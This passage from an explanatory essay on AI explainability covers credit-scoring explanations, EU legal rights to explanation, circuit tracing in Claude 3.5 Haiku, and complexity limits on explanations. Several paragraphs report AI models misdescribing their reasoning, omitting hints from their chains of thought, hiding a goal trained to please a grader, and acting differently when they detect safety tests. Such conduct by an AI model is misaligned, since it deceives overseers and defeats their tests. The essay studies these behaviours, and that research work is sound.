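| Ewa | | 2 | 3 | 60 | Refused |
| Femi | Ten years at the same address | 2 | 0 | 30 | Approved |
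| Greta | No late payment | 2 | 0 | 30 | Approved |
| Hugh | Owes $8,000 | 0 | 3 | 50 | Approved |

The bank refused Ewa rather than Femi because she moved in only a year ago, rather than Greta because of the late payment, and rather than Hugh because of the debt. All three explanations are true, and they don't conflict because each answers a different question. If Ewa asks only "Why me?", the bank has to guess which contrast she has in mind. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, cite a finding from the social sciences that people tend to prefer such contrastive explanations.

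### What an audience brings to an explanation

Besides the contrast, a good answer depends on what the audience already knows, what it wants to do and how much it can take in.

A doctor may know a great deal about a disease and nothing about neural networks. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) recommend that anyone who offers an explanation method state how much its users must know about machine learning and how much about the subject area. Páez points out that nobody expects doctors or parole officers to become computer scientists before they use a model. Páez also agrees with Miller and colleagues that AI researchers often build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users.

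The audience's purpose determines how deep an explanation should go. A functional explanation of a light switch is enough for someone who wants to turn on the light, but someone who wants to repair the switch needs to know its mechanism. How much the audience can take in also matters, as the apartment experiment with eight visible weights showed.

Some definitions of explainable AI mention the audience explicitly. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 publications and found no agreed definition. They started from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. The choice of details and whether they make anything clear both depend on the listener, so the researchers included the audience in their definition. Under that definition,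 an AI is explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines explaining something as communicating information about it that enables a presumed audience to reach a *justified* understanding of it. What counts as justified understanding varies with the audience's goals and abilities. A listener who wants to build the same Lego model of Hogwarts as the speaker needs a usable account of how the speaker built it. Feeling that one understands is not enough, since followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory presumably feel that they understand American politics. Lazar's definition is therefore safer than the one Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give, which a clear and simple falsehood could meet, at least as they word it.

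### The people around a system

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) identifies the audiences for an explanation in detail, using the example of a system that assesses loan risk. It takes their roles from a 2018 paper by Tomsett and colleagues, and the questions they ask from Marr's levels of analysis. The system is opaque to people in a given role if they lack the knowledge that role requires.

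| Role | In the loan example | Main question | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Clerk who enters the data and receives the result | What does the system do? | Top (task) |
| Executor | Bank officer who acts on the result | Why does it do that? | Top (task) |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why? | Top (task) |
| Data-subject | Earlier borrower whose records trained the system | Why? | Top (task) |
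| Examiner | Regulator or auditor | Why? | Top (task) |
| Creator | Engineer | How does it do it, and where? | Middle (algorithm) and bottom (hardware) |

*What*-questions are about which outputs go with which inputs. An operator needs to know, for example, whether to type a date of birth with the year first. *Why*-questions, in Zednik's sense, are about what the inputs and outputs stand for in the world, and whether the system follows a real pattern in the world. An executor needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk, and an examiner needs to know whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with risk.

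Zednik illustrates the difference with a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a network that sorted photographs of friendly and enemy tanks by the weather in them, much as the husky classifier relied on snow. Someone who knew only *what* the network did would have seen correct labels, but an officer deciding whether to fire needs to know *why* they were correct.

*How*-questions are about the steps between input and output. Zednik's example is a study by Hupkes and colleagues (2018) of networks that work out expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could finish the inner brackets first, or keep a running total from left to right and flip signs when needed. After reading the 3, it should hold −1 with the first method and 6 with the second. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read such intermediate values from the activations, and the results fitted the running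 total better. This finding could help an engineer repair the network, but it would be no use to someone who only wants the answer.

*Where*-questions are about hardware and mostly concern engineers. But investigators of a fatal self-driving car accident may need to find the chip that processed the last few seconds of data, and an applicant may want to know which country's laws cover the servers that hold her records.

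On this scheme, most people involved with a system need to know how its inputs and outputs relate to the world, and they don't need to look inside it. That seems right, and it explains why research on the inner workings of networks can succeed without helping applicants.

The scheme assigns questions to roles a little too neatly, though. Ewa's most useful question may be whether a smaller debt would have changed the decision. This is about which outputs go with which inputs, so by Zednik's definition it is a what-question, which the scheme assigns to the clerk. Zednik also credits examiners with how-questions in the paper's conclusion. The table probably works better as a guide to what people in each role usually ask first.

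The scheme also leaves out the general public, an audience Lazar considers essential. Lazar argues that governments and large platforms use AI to govern people, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately. A private letter to each applicant doesn't make this possible, because it reveals nothing about how the system treats everyone else.

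### One refusal, four explanations

The clerk who handled Ewa's application needs to know only to enter income in thousands of dollars a month and time at the address in completed years, and to treat any risk above 50 as a refusal. This is also enough to spot a likely mistake, such as entering yearly income. If the clerk had entered Ewa's yearly income, 48, h₁ would have been 0 and the risk 50, and the bank would have approved the loan.

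Ewa should hear that her risk was 60, that the limit is 50, and that the late payment counted against her because she has been at her address for less than four years. The bank would have approved her if she had not paid late, had owed $2,000 less, had earned $1,000 a month more, or had lived there a year longer. With this information, she can check the facts, dispute the late payment or pay off some debt. She shouldn't take the list as a guide to what makes people repay loans. Sokol and Flach warn that following advice can change a model's output even if the advice doesn't identify a real-world cause. For example, another year at the same address may not make Ewa any more able to repay.

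The engineer needs the three equations and an explanation of the middle units. The unit h₁ measures debt beyond two months' income, and h₂ measures late payments, which matter less the longer someone has stayed at one address. If the bank decides to stop treating recent movers differently, deleting the address from h₂ is not enough, because h₂ would then be 4 for anyone with one late payment, and both Ewa and Femi would have a risk of 70. If the engineer also lowers the weight on h₂ from 10 to 5, both have a risk of 50 and get their loans.

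The regulator wants to know how the network treats different groups. Say that 200 applicants have the same income and debt as Ewa and, like her, one late payment, and that 50 of them were born abroad. The network refuses applicants who moved into their home less than two years ago, which rules out 30 of the 50 born abroad and 30 of the other 150.

| Born abroad | Applicants | Refused | Share refused |
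|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| No | 150 | 30 | 20% |

The network has no input for country of birth, so a list of its inputs would not reveal that it treats applicants differently by birthplace. The regulator can find the reason for the gap by setting every applicant's time at the address to four years and running the network again. It then approves all 200. Whether the gap is acceptable depends partly on how often recent movers actually fail to repay. If 11% of recent movers with one late payment had failed to repay earlier loans, compared with 10% of other people with one late payment, the bank would have a poor excuse for treating them so differently.

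### What the law entitles people to hear

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) that it does.

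A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to disclose more, it cited trade secrecy. A court in Vienna later appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a year's worth of other people's scores disclosed so that CK could check that the information was accurate.

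The Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had *actually applied* to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have led to a different result, as Ewa's list does. It based these requirements on what the explanation is for, since people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

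The Court ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude trade secrets from the right in general, which an Austrian statute had done. A judge may therefore see the formula while CK gets a short account in plain language.

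The Court also held that the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. But Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, observes that the reasons for wanting explanations of automated decisions often call for explanations that are difficult or impossible to obtain. If this is true of a model, a company that relies on the model alone to make such decisions would seem to be breaking the law, however accurate the model is.

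Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The organisation that uses the system must answer, and the system's maker must supply the information needed to do so. The right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers creditworthiness assessments, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

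The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and makes no exception for Article 86, so on paper the right to an explanation already applies. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before they take effect. Most systems already on the market by then will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps an old system might therefore never owe Ewa an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe her one under the GDPR.

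The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles for explainable AI in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs and operate only under the conditions it was designed for. Its explanations should be meaningful to their intended users and correctly reflect how the system reached its output. NIST treats being understandable and being accurate as separate requirements, and an explanation can meet either without the other.

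### Whether any satisfying story will do

If a good explanation depends on its audience, one might worry that anything an audience finds satisfying counts as an explanation. Páez wants explanations of AI to fit their users, but he says that van Fraassen's theory lacks any objectivity. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon developed this objection in 1987. Van Fraassen requires answers to be true, but they argued that his theory sets no limit on what may count as relevant. Under this theory, a believer in astrology could ask why President Kennedy died on the day he did, and a true statement about the positions of the planets could count as the explanation.

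This is a serious problem for a general theory of explanation, but much less of one for explanations of models. Whether an output depended on something is a fact about the model that people can often check. The bank might truthfully tell Ewa that she applied on a Tuesday, and if she is superstitious she might accept that as the reason. But the network has no input for the day of the week, so it would have refused the same application on a Wednesday.

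The audience therefore decides which question the explanation answers, and its needs determine which facts to include, in how much detail and in which words. Whoever the audience is, those facts must be true of the model and the output must have depended on them. This is why the four explanations of Ewa's refusal can differ so much without contradicting one another. The account that CK received did not meet these requirements, because it implied very good credit when the profile behind the refusal implied the opposite. The Court accordingly held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the account and the profile.

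An explanation can be true and relevant and still mislead the person who receives it. Suppose the bank tells Ewa only that it would have approved her with $2,000 less debt. This is true, the decision did depend on her debt, and it may be all she needs to know if she plans to save up and apply again. But it leaves out the role of her address, which she would need to know about to complain of discrimination and which the bank has an obvious interest in omitting. Taking the audience seriously makes the standard stricter here, because the facts must be chosen to serve Ewa's purposes rather than the bank's.

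### When the simple version is no longer accurate

A true answer is sometimes too long for the person who needs it, even when the network has only two middle units. Suppose the bank wants to publish a one-sentence rule on its website: "We refuse people who have paid late in the past year and owe more than two months' income." The rule gives the right result for Ewa, but the network approves 140 of the 200 applicants with her income, debt and payment record. Adding "and who moved in less than two years ago" makes the rule correct for all 200. But it is still wrong about someone with Ewa's income who has never paid late and owes $15,000, because the network refuses that person, with a risk of 55. A network with hundreds of middle units could easily have too many exceptions to fit in a sentence a customer would read.

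Sokol and Flach describe a similar tension between *completeness*, which means that an explanation carries over to other cases, and *soundness*, which means that it describes the case at hand without distorting it. One way to avoid the tension is to explain only the case at hand. The bank can tell Ewa accurately why it refused her without stating a general rule, and she may not need one. But her explanation doesn't help the regulator or the public, who need to know about everybody. They could use the website's rule if it came with an accurate count of how often it is wrong and for whom, much as scientists use idealisations whose limits they know. A rule that was wrong mainly about people born abroad would be useless to the regulator, even if it was rarely wrong.

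Another option is to change the model until the simple explanation becomes true. After the engineer's repair, each late payment adds 20 points to anyone's risk, and the bank can publish that rule without exceptions. But the repair also changes some decisions. Someone with Ewa's income and debt, two late payments and ten years at the same address had a risk of 30 before and has a risk of 70 now, so the bank refuses a loan it would have granted before. If the old network was better at predicting who repays, making the explanation clearer harms the bank and some of its customers.

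Where neither option is acceptable, Zednik suggests that society may have to rely on experts, such as a witness who testifies in court about a system that the defendant cannot follow. People already accept much of science on the word of experts. The defendant may then be justified in believing that the decision was sound or unsound, but still doesn't understand it. This probably wouldn't satisfy Lazar, who wants ordinary competent citizens to be able to judge for themselves whether those in power use it legitimately. Relying on experts also requires an expert who understands the system, and for the largest networks there may not be one.

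## How much of large language models has been explained

Nobody understands a large language model as well as Nanda and colleagues understand their adding network. Researchers have only partial explanations of how particular models produced particular outputs. Some of the most detailed come from two papers Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Like other language models, Haiku writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

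### From activations to a graph

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, which uses a much larger set of artificial units, called features, to reproduce what the ordinary units do. The training rewards accurate copying and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of about 235 were active at each token. Researchers name a feature by reading passages that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might make the model more likely to output "Austin".

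The next step is to draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt, with arrows from the words of the prompt through the active features to the output. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by a weight. If the "Texas" feature had an activation of 3 and the weight from it to "say Austin" were 0.5, the arrow's strength would be 1.5. A feature's activation is the sum of the strengths of its incoming arrows, if that sum exceeds a threshold.

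To make these sums match the original model exactly, the researchers copy the model's attention (which words it drew information from) and hold it fixed. They also add an error term, which nobody can interpret, for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they discard the weak ones. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other points in the graph but only about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. People then group similar features by hand.

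The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers have to test it on the original model. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku used the intermediate step.

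### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku correctly answers 95 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, rather than by adding the columns from right to left. In the path of its graph that estimates the sum, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In another path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer.

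The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs something like it. A feature adds up a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is high enough, which we can take to mean above zero. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Let p be the contribution of the first number and q that of the second. The feature must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so

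p(1) + q(4) > 0
p(2) + q(3) > 0

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore needs features for particular combinations before it can represent the sum.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing features in Haiku itself as it added 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 of 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The account is therefore better at predicting which part of the answer will change than at predicting the new digit.

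The strongest evidence comes from text that isn't an arithmetic exercise. The same table feature was active when Haiku was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. An explanation found with one kind of prompt had correctly predicted how the output would change on a very different kind, which is a much harder test than fitting the original prompt. Lindsey and colleagues don't explain how Haiku determines that a journal reference calls for addition.

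### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify, that their published examples are a biased sample of successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and a feeling of understanding is poor evidence by itself, but they support their examples with interventions.

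Other figures measure how closely the substitute network copies the original. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%. The other 78.3% has not necessarily been explained, because a feature can help copy the model without anyone knowing what it means. Small errors also add up from layer to layer. A smaller, 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of only about 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues ran this model with features in place of its ordinary units and no error terms, on text for which the original had predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's only half the time.

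The graphs also leave attention unexplained. They show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. This can hide an essential step, as when Haiku gives the French for the opposite of "small". One crucial interaction there works by changing where the model attends, and Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their own method. Interpreting a graph also took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary of the two papers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

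These gaps were still open in 2026. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training transcoders and drawing graphs, still holds attention fixed and lists the cost of training as a limitation. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that training transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and that it remains intractable for the largest models. They still cite the 50% match from the 18-layer model and say that researchers have not sufficiently explored how well the method works on other models, including larger ones.

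*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead breaks a model down into components of its weights, but its graphs have a similar limitation. An arrow shows how strongly one component influenced another on a given input but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. Similarly, someone who knew that Ewa's debt added 10 points to her risk score, but not that the bank's network counts only debt above two months' income, couldn't predict what her score would be if her debt were slightly smaller.

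### How far the features can be trusted

The features depend partly on the tool that extracts them. Many researchers use a simpler relative of the transcoder, the sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as features. Barez and colleagues report that if researchers train two sparse autoencoders on the same language model and data but start from different random weights, often fewer than half of the features appear in both. Common, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. This makes it risky to treat any one feature as a natural unit of the model's computation, especially since many different descriptions can pass the same tests.

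Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders find much the same *subspaces*, the wider sets of directions that groups of features occupy, even when the single features differ. It is therefore safer to claim that a model represents something within a certain subspace than to claim that one particular feature represents it.

A feature's name can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Someone who relied on the name would wrongly predict that the general feature was active.

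Barez and colleagues credit the field with finding interpretable features, identifying circuits for particular tasks and changing models' behaviour in targeted ways, but they say that many behaviours remain unexplained and that the tools often work less well on unfamiliar inputs. Even careful explanations of tiny networks sometimes need revision, so there is little reason to expect explanations of far larger models to be more final. In 2023, researchers proposed an algorithm to explain networks trained on group operations, a broad class of ways to combine two things, including addition on a clock. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader account.

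### Asking the model instead

Asking a model how it reached its answer is much easier than tracing its computation, but the model's account can be wrong. After Haiku had answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, so Haiku had not switched to the method it described. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process that did not have to match those explanations.

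Anthropic notes in its summary that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. It concludes that talking to a system can reveal only so much and that researchers should look inside. One might instead object that people are no better, so it can seem unfair to demand more from a model when a court asks a judge for reasons and not for a brain scan.

The addition example is weaker evidence against the comparison with people than it first appears. Haiku's explanation misdescribed its method but correctly identified 36 and 59 as the numbers the answer depended on. People often misdescribe their mental methods too, and a court or a loan applicant usually cares more about which facts affected a decision than about the method used to reach it. Models' explanations also misrepresent what influenced their answers, which is a more serious problem.

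Researchers test whether a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, reveals what influenced its answer. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

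These figures are rough. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between studies mean little. Mentioning a hint also doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is accurate. But even the best model in Young's tests didn't mention the hint in about one in ten of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

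People misreport their reasons too, and these rates alone don't show that models are worse. But a model's reasons are much easier to test. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the stated reasoning implies. If a language model says that it refused Ewa because of her debt, the bank can lower the debt in the prompt and run the model again. Nobody can rerun a case this way with a human judge, who would remember the first hearing. The comparison with people is therefore a fair argument for accepting a model's reasons only if they have passed such a test.

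The test checks which inputs mattered but not how the model used them. It would not have detected Haiku's mistake about its own method, because changing 36 or 59 changes the answer whichever method the model uses.

Barez and colleagues note that a model's account of itself may also contradict itself when someone rephrases the question, sound too confident, or conceal the model's aims. Training can help, and models trained to disclose hidden objectives have done so quite accurately, but a model's statements cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to cater to the known biases of an automated grader, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, even soup. The model tended not to disclose this goal when asked directly. But features for the grader's biases were active in every conversation with a user, and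 suppressing them changed the soup ingredient it suggested from chocolate to vegetables.

### Complete explanations or useful ones

With so much still unexplained, researchers disagree about what to aim for. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the adding network, and his colleagues argued in 2025 that people can make models safer without fully understanding them. Barez and colleagues call this position *pragmatic*. They say its supporters choose practical problems on which they can measure progress and use whatever method works, even if that means never looking inside the model.

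Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the appeal of this approach. The model behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test, so its good behaviour in tests was hard to interpret. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, suppressed it and ran the tests again. They learned something useful about how the model behaved when it didn't recognise a test, without having to explain how the recognition worked.

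The *ambitious* side, represented by Leo Gao, wants to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible, because a dangerous mechanism could be in a part nobody has explained. Gao proposes starting with loose standards and tightening them until researchers can show that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, but admits that current tools fall far short of this. Most results so far come from small networks in controlled settings, and analysing the largest models in fine detail may take too many resources to be practical. Some researchers therefore train new networks to be easier to understand, for example by forcing most of their weights to zero, but it is unclear whether this can lead to complete explanations either.

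I think the pragmatic side has the better case when the aim is to find a particular problem, and the ambitious side when the aim is to show that there is none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a method would detect such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%

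A method that detected 95% of hidden goals would lower the chance that one remains to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues say that someone using their graphs might find a problem by luck but could easily miss one. Researchers don't necessarily need a complete explanation to reach 95%, but they need to know how much their method covers, and nobody can currently measure that well.

Barez and colleagues report that interventions like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 often work less well on related tasks than on the examples used to develop them. A better explanation might fix this weakness, because someone who knows only that suppressing a direction had the desired effect can't predict where it will stop working. In the terms used earlier for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, that person can answer one what-if question and perhaps a few similar ones.

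### Explanations that AI systems write and check

People cannot explain a large model feature by feature. At one minute each, the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder would take one person 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. Researchers have therefore turned to other AI systems for help.

In a common procedure from 2023, one language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model is given only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on new passages. The description scores high if the predictions match the real activations. Newer systems also describe circuits, choose their own experiments and test the results by intervening on the model. Some researchers train networks to translate activations directly into words.

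The scoring step is a version of the prediction tests researchers have used on people, and it has the same limits. A description can correctly predict when a feature is active and still be wrong about what the rest of the model does with it. Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that human labels were generally more reliable than automatic ones, and that no automatic way of grouping features was good enough for their graphs. Automation has improved since then, but it is not clear how much access to a model's internals contributes. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents investigating another model gained no clear advantage from tools that gave them this access, compared with trying inputs and watching the outputs.

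They also warn that an AI system may repeat the same error across every feature it describes, report only its successes, or produce explanations that match what the researchers want to hear. If researchers then use the results to train the next system, the errors can reinforce themselves. As one safeguard, they suggest that experts check a random sample of perhaps 5% of the explanations without knowing which ones the system has flagged. At a minute each, checking 5% of the explanations for Haiku's features would take one person more than 12 years, so in practice the experts would have to check a much smaller share.

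Whether any of this gives people understanding depends on what they learn from it. Someone who learns that Haiku estimates the size of a sum and looks up its last digit can predict what will happen if a researcher disables one of the two paths. They understand this equally well whether a person or an AI system discovered it, as long as it is true and they have good reason to believe it. But a database of 30 million descriptions that nobody reads gives people at most assurance, which is only as good as the evidence that the checking system is reliable. If that system is another large language model, people have to get this evidence mostly by testing it on cases where they already know the right explanation, and there are still few such cases for large models.

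## The argument that exact explanations must be too long

Better tools may close many of the gaps in what researchers can explain about language models, but according to one argument, no tool can make an exact explanation of a sufficiently complex model short enough for anyone to use. The argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest description that loses no information.

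### The shortest program

Compare two strings of 32 binary digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101
11010001110010111010000101100111

A string that consists of "01" written sixteen times is easy to describe, and a million repetitions would take hardly any longer to describe. A string that looks like a record of coin tosses has no obvious description shorter than itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a string of a million binary digits, this might be a few hundred bits if the string just repeats "01", and about a million if it comes from coin tosses.

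Irregular strings are much more common than regular ones. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than those strings. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be produced by such a program.

The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter, whose length is the same for every program. A more serious problem is that no method can find the shortest program for every string. Finding a short program shows that a string is simple, but failing to find one does not show that it is complex. Above a certain level of complexity, nobody can even prove that a particular string is that complex.

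A function has a Kolmogorov complexity too, which is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input.

### Why a shorter explanation is wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function f and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem states that if the complexity of g, K(g), is less than the complexity of f, K(f), by more than some constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

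Suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. Then the shortest program for g, which has length K(g), would also compute f. Since K(f) is the length of the *shortest* program for f, K(g) can't be smaller than K(f).

The theorem is correct and follows almost directly from the definition. The proof doesn't need the constant. Rudin made much the same point without mathematics, arguing that people could use a perfect explanation in place of the original model. Rao adds a precise length, K(f), below which no explanation can be perfect.

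The length of the shortest program that computes the same function as a network has little to do with how many weights the network has. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 has about 227,000 weights, or 7.3 million bits at 32 bits each. If the network gets every sum right and we only need to reproduce its answers, the Python code `lambda a,b:(a+b)%113` is enough, at 20 characters, or 160 bits. If we also need to reproduce the exact scores it gives to all 113 possible answers, the shortest program might be nearly as long as the weights, because the scores contain small errors with no known pattern. So the same network can be simple or complex depending on how precisely we want to explain its output.

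Rao gives a formula in which a network's complexity grows with the number of weights. This is a valid upper limit, since anyone can describe the network by writing out its weights. But Rao later treats it as an estimate, even though a large network may compute a simple function.

The theorem also covers only behavioural faithfulness. The two programs that add the numbers from 1 to n in different ways have the same Kolmogorov complexity, and either would count as a perfect explanation of the other.

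### Random functions and a correction

An explanation that is wrong about one input in a trillion would satisfy most people. To show that short explanations can be wrong far more often, Rao considers random functions that take n yes-or-no values and return a yes or no. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a coin toss decides the output for each. According to Rao's Theorem 2.21, any explanation shorter than about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs for nearly all such functions.

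This range is too wide. With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 inputs. An explanation could store the right output for the first 60% of them, which takes about 629,000 bits, and answer 0 for the rest. About half of those guesses would be right, so the explanation would be wrong for only about 20% of all inputs, yet it would be far shorter than the million or so bits the theorem requires.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao multiplies the number of explanations of up to k bits, which is less than 2ᵏ⁺¹, by the chance that a given one matches a random function on at least three-quarters of the inputs, which is at most about 2^(−0.18 × 2ⁿ). The product is tiny if k is well below 0.18 × 2ⁿ, but if k is close to 2ⁿ, it is far greater than 1 and rules nothing out.

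Rate-distortion theory, which studies how short a description can be if it may contain some errors, gives the right threshold. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) sets out the formula for yes-or-no data:

bits needed per input = H(p) − H(D)

Here p is the share of inputs whose output is 1, D is the share of errors allowed, and H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). For coin tosses, p is 1/2 and H(p) is 1. If a quarter of the outputs may be wrong, H(D) is 0.81, so H(p) − H(D) is 0.19 bits per input.

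The outputs of a function with n binary inputs and one binary output form a string of 2ⁿ bits, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ such functions. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* gives the number of strings that differ from a given string in at most a certain share of places. For a quarter of the places, this number is about 2 to the power of 0.81 × 2ⁿ, so an explanation that may be wrong on up to a quarter of inputs can serve only that many functions. Covering all the functions therefore takes about 2 to the power of 0.19 × 2ⁿ explanations, and telling that many apart takes 0.19 × 2ⁿ bits.

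| Length of explanation, in bits per input | Errors if it stores part of the outputs and answers 0 elsewhere | Fewest errors possible for a typical random function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.19 | 41% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 8% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Rao's theorem therefore still holds if we replace 2ⁿ − n with about 0.19 × 2ⁿ. For 20 inputs the threshold is about 198,000 bits, and every further input doubles it. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, nobody could write an explanation that was right even three-quarters of the time for a typical random function.

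Trained networks are not random functions, though. Knowing a random function's outputs for half its inputs tells you nothing about the other half, so no training method could produce a network that did well on new examples of it. A network that recognises 97% of unfamiliar handwritten digits must have found some regularity, and that regularity allows a shorter description.

### Complex models with good short explanations

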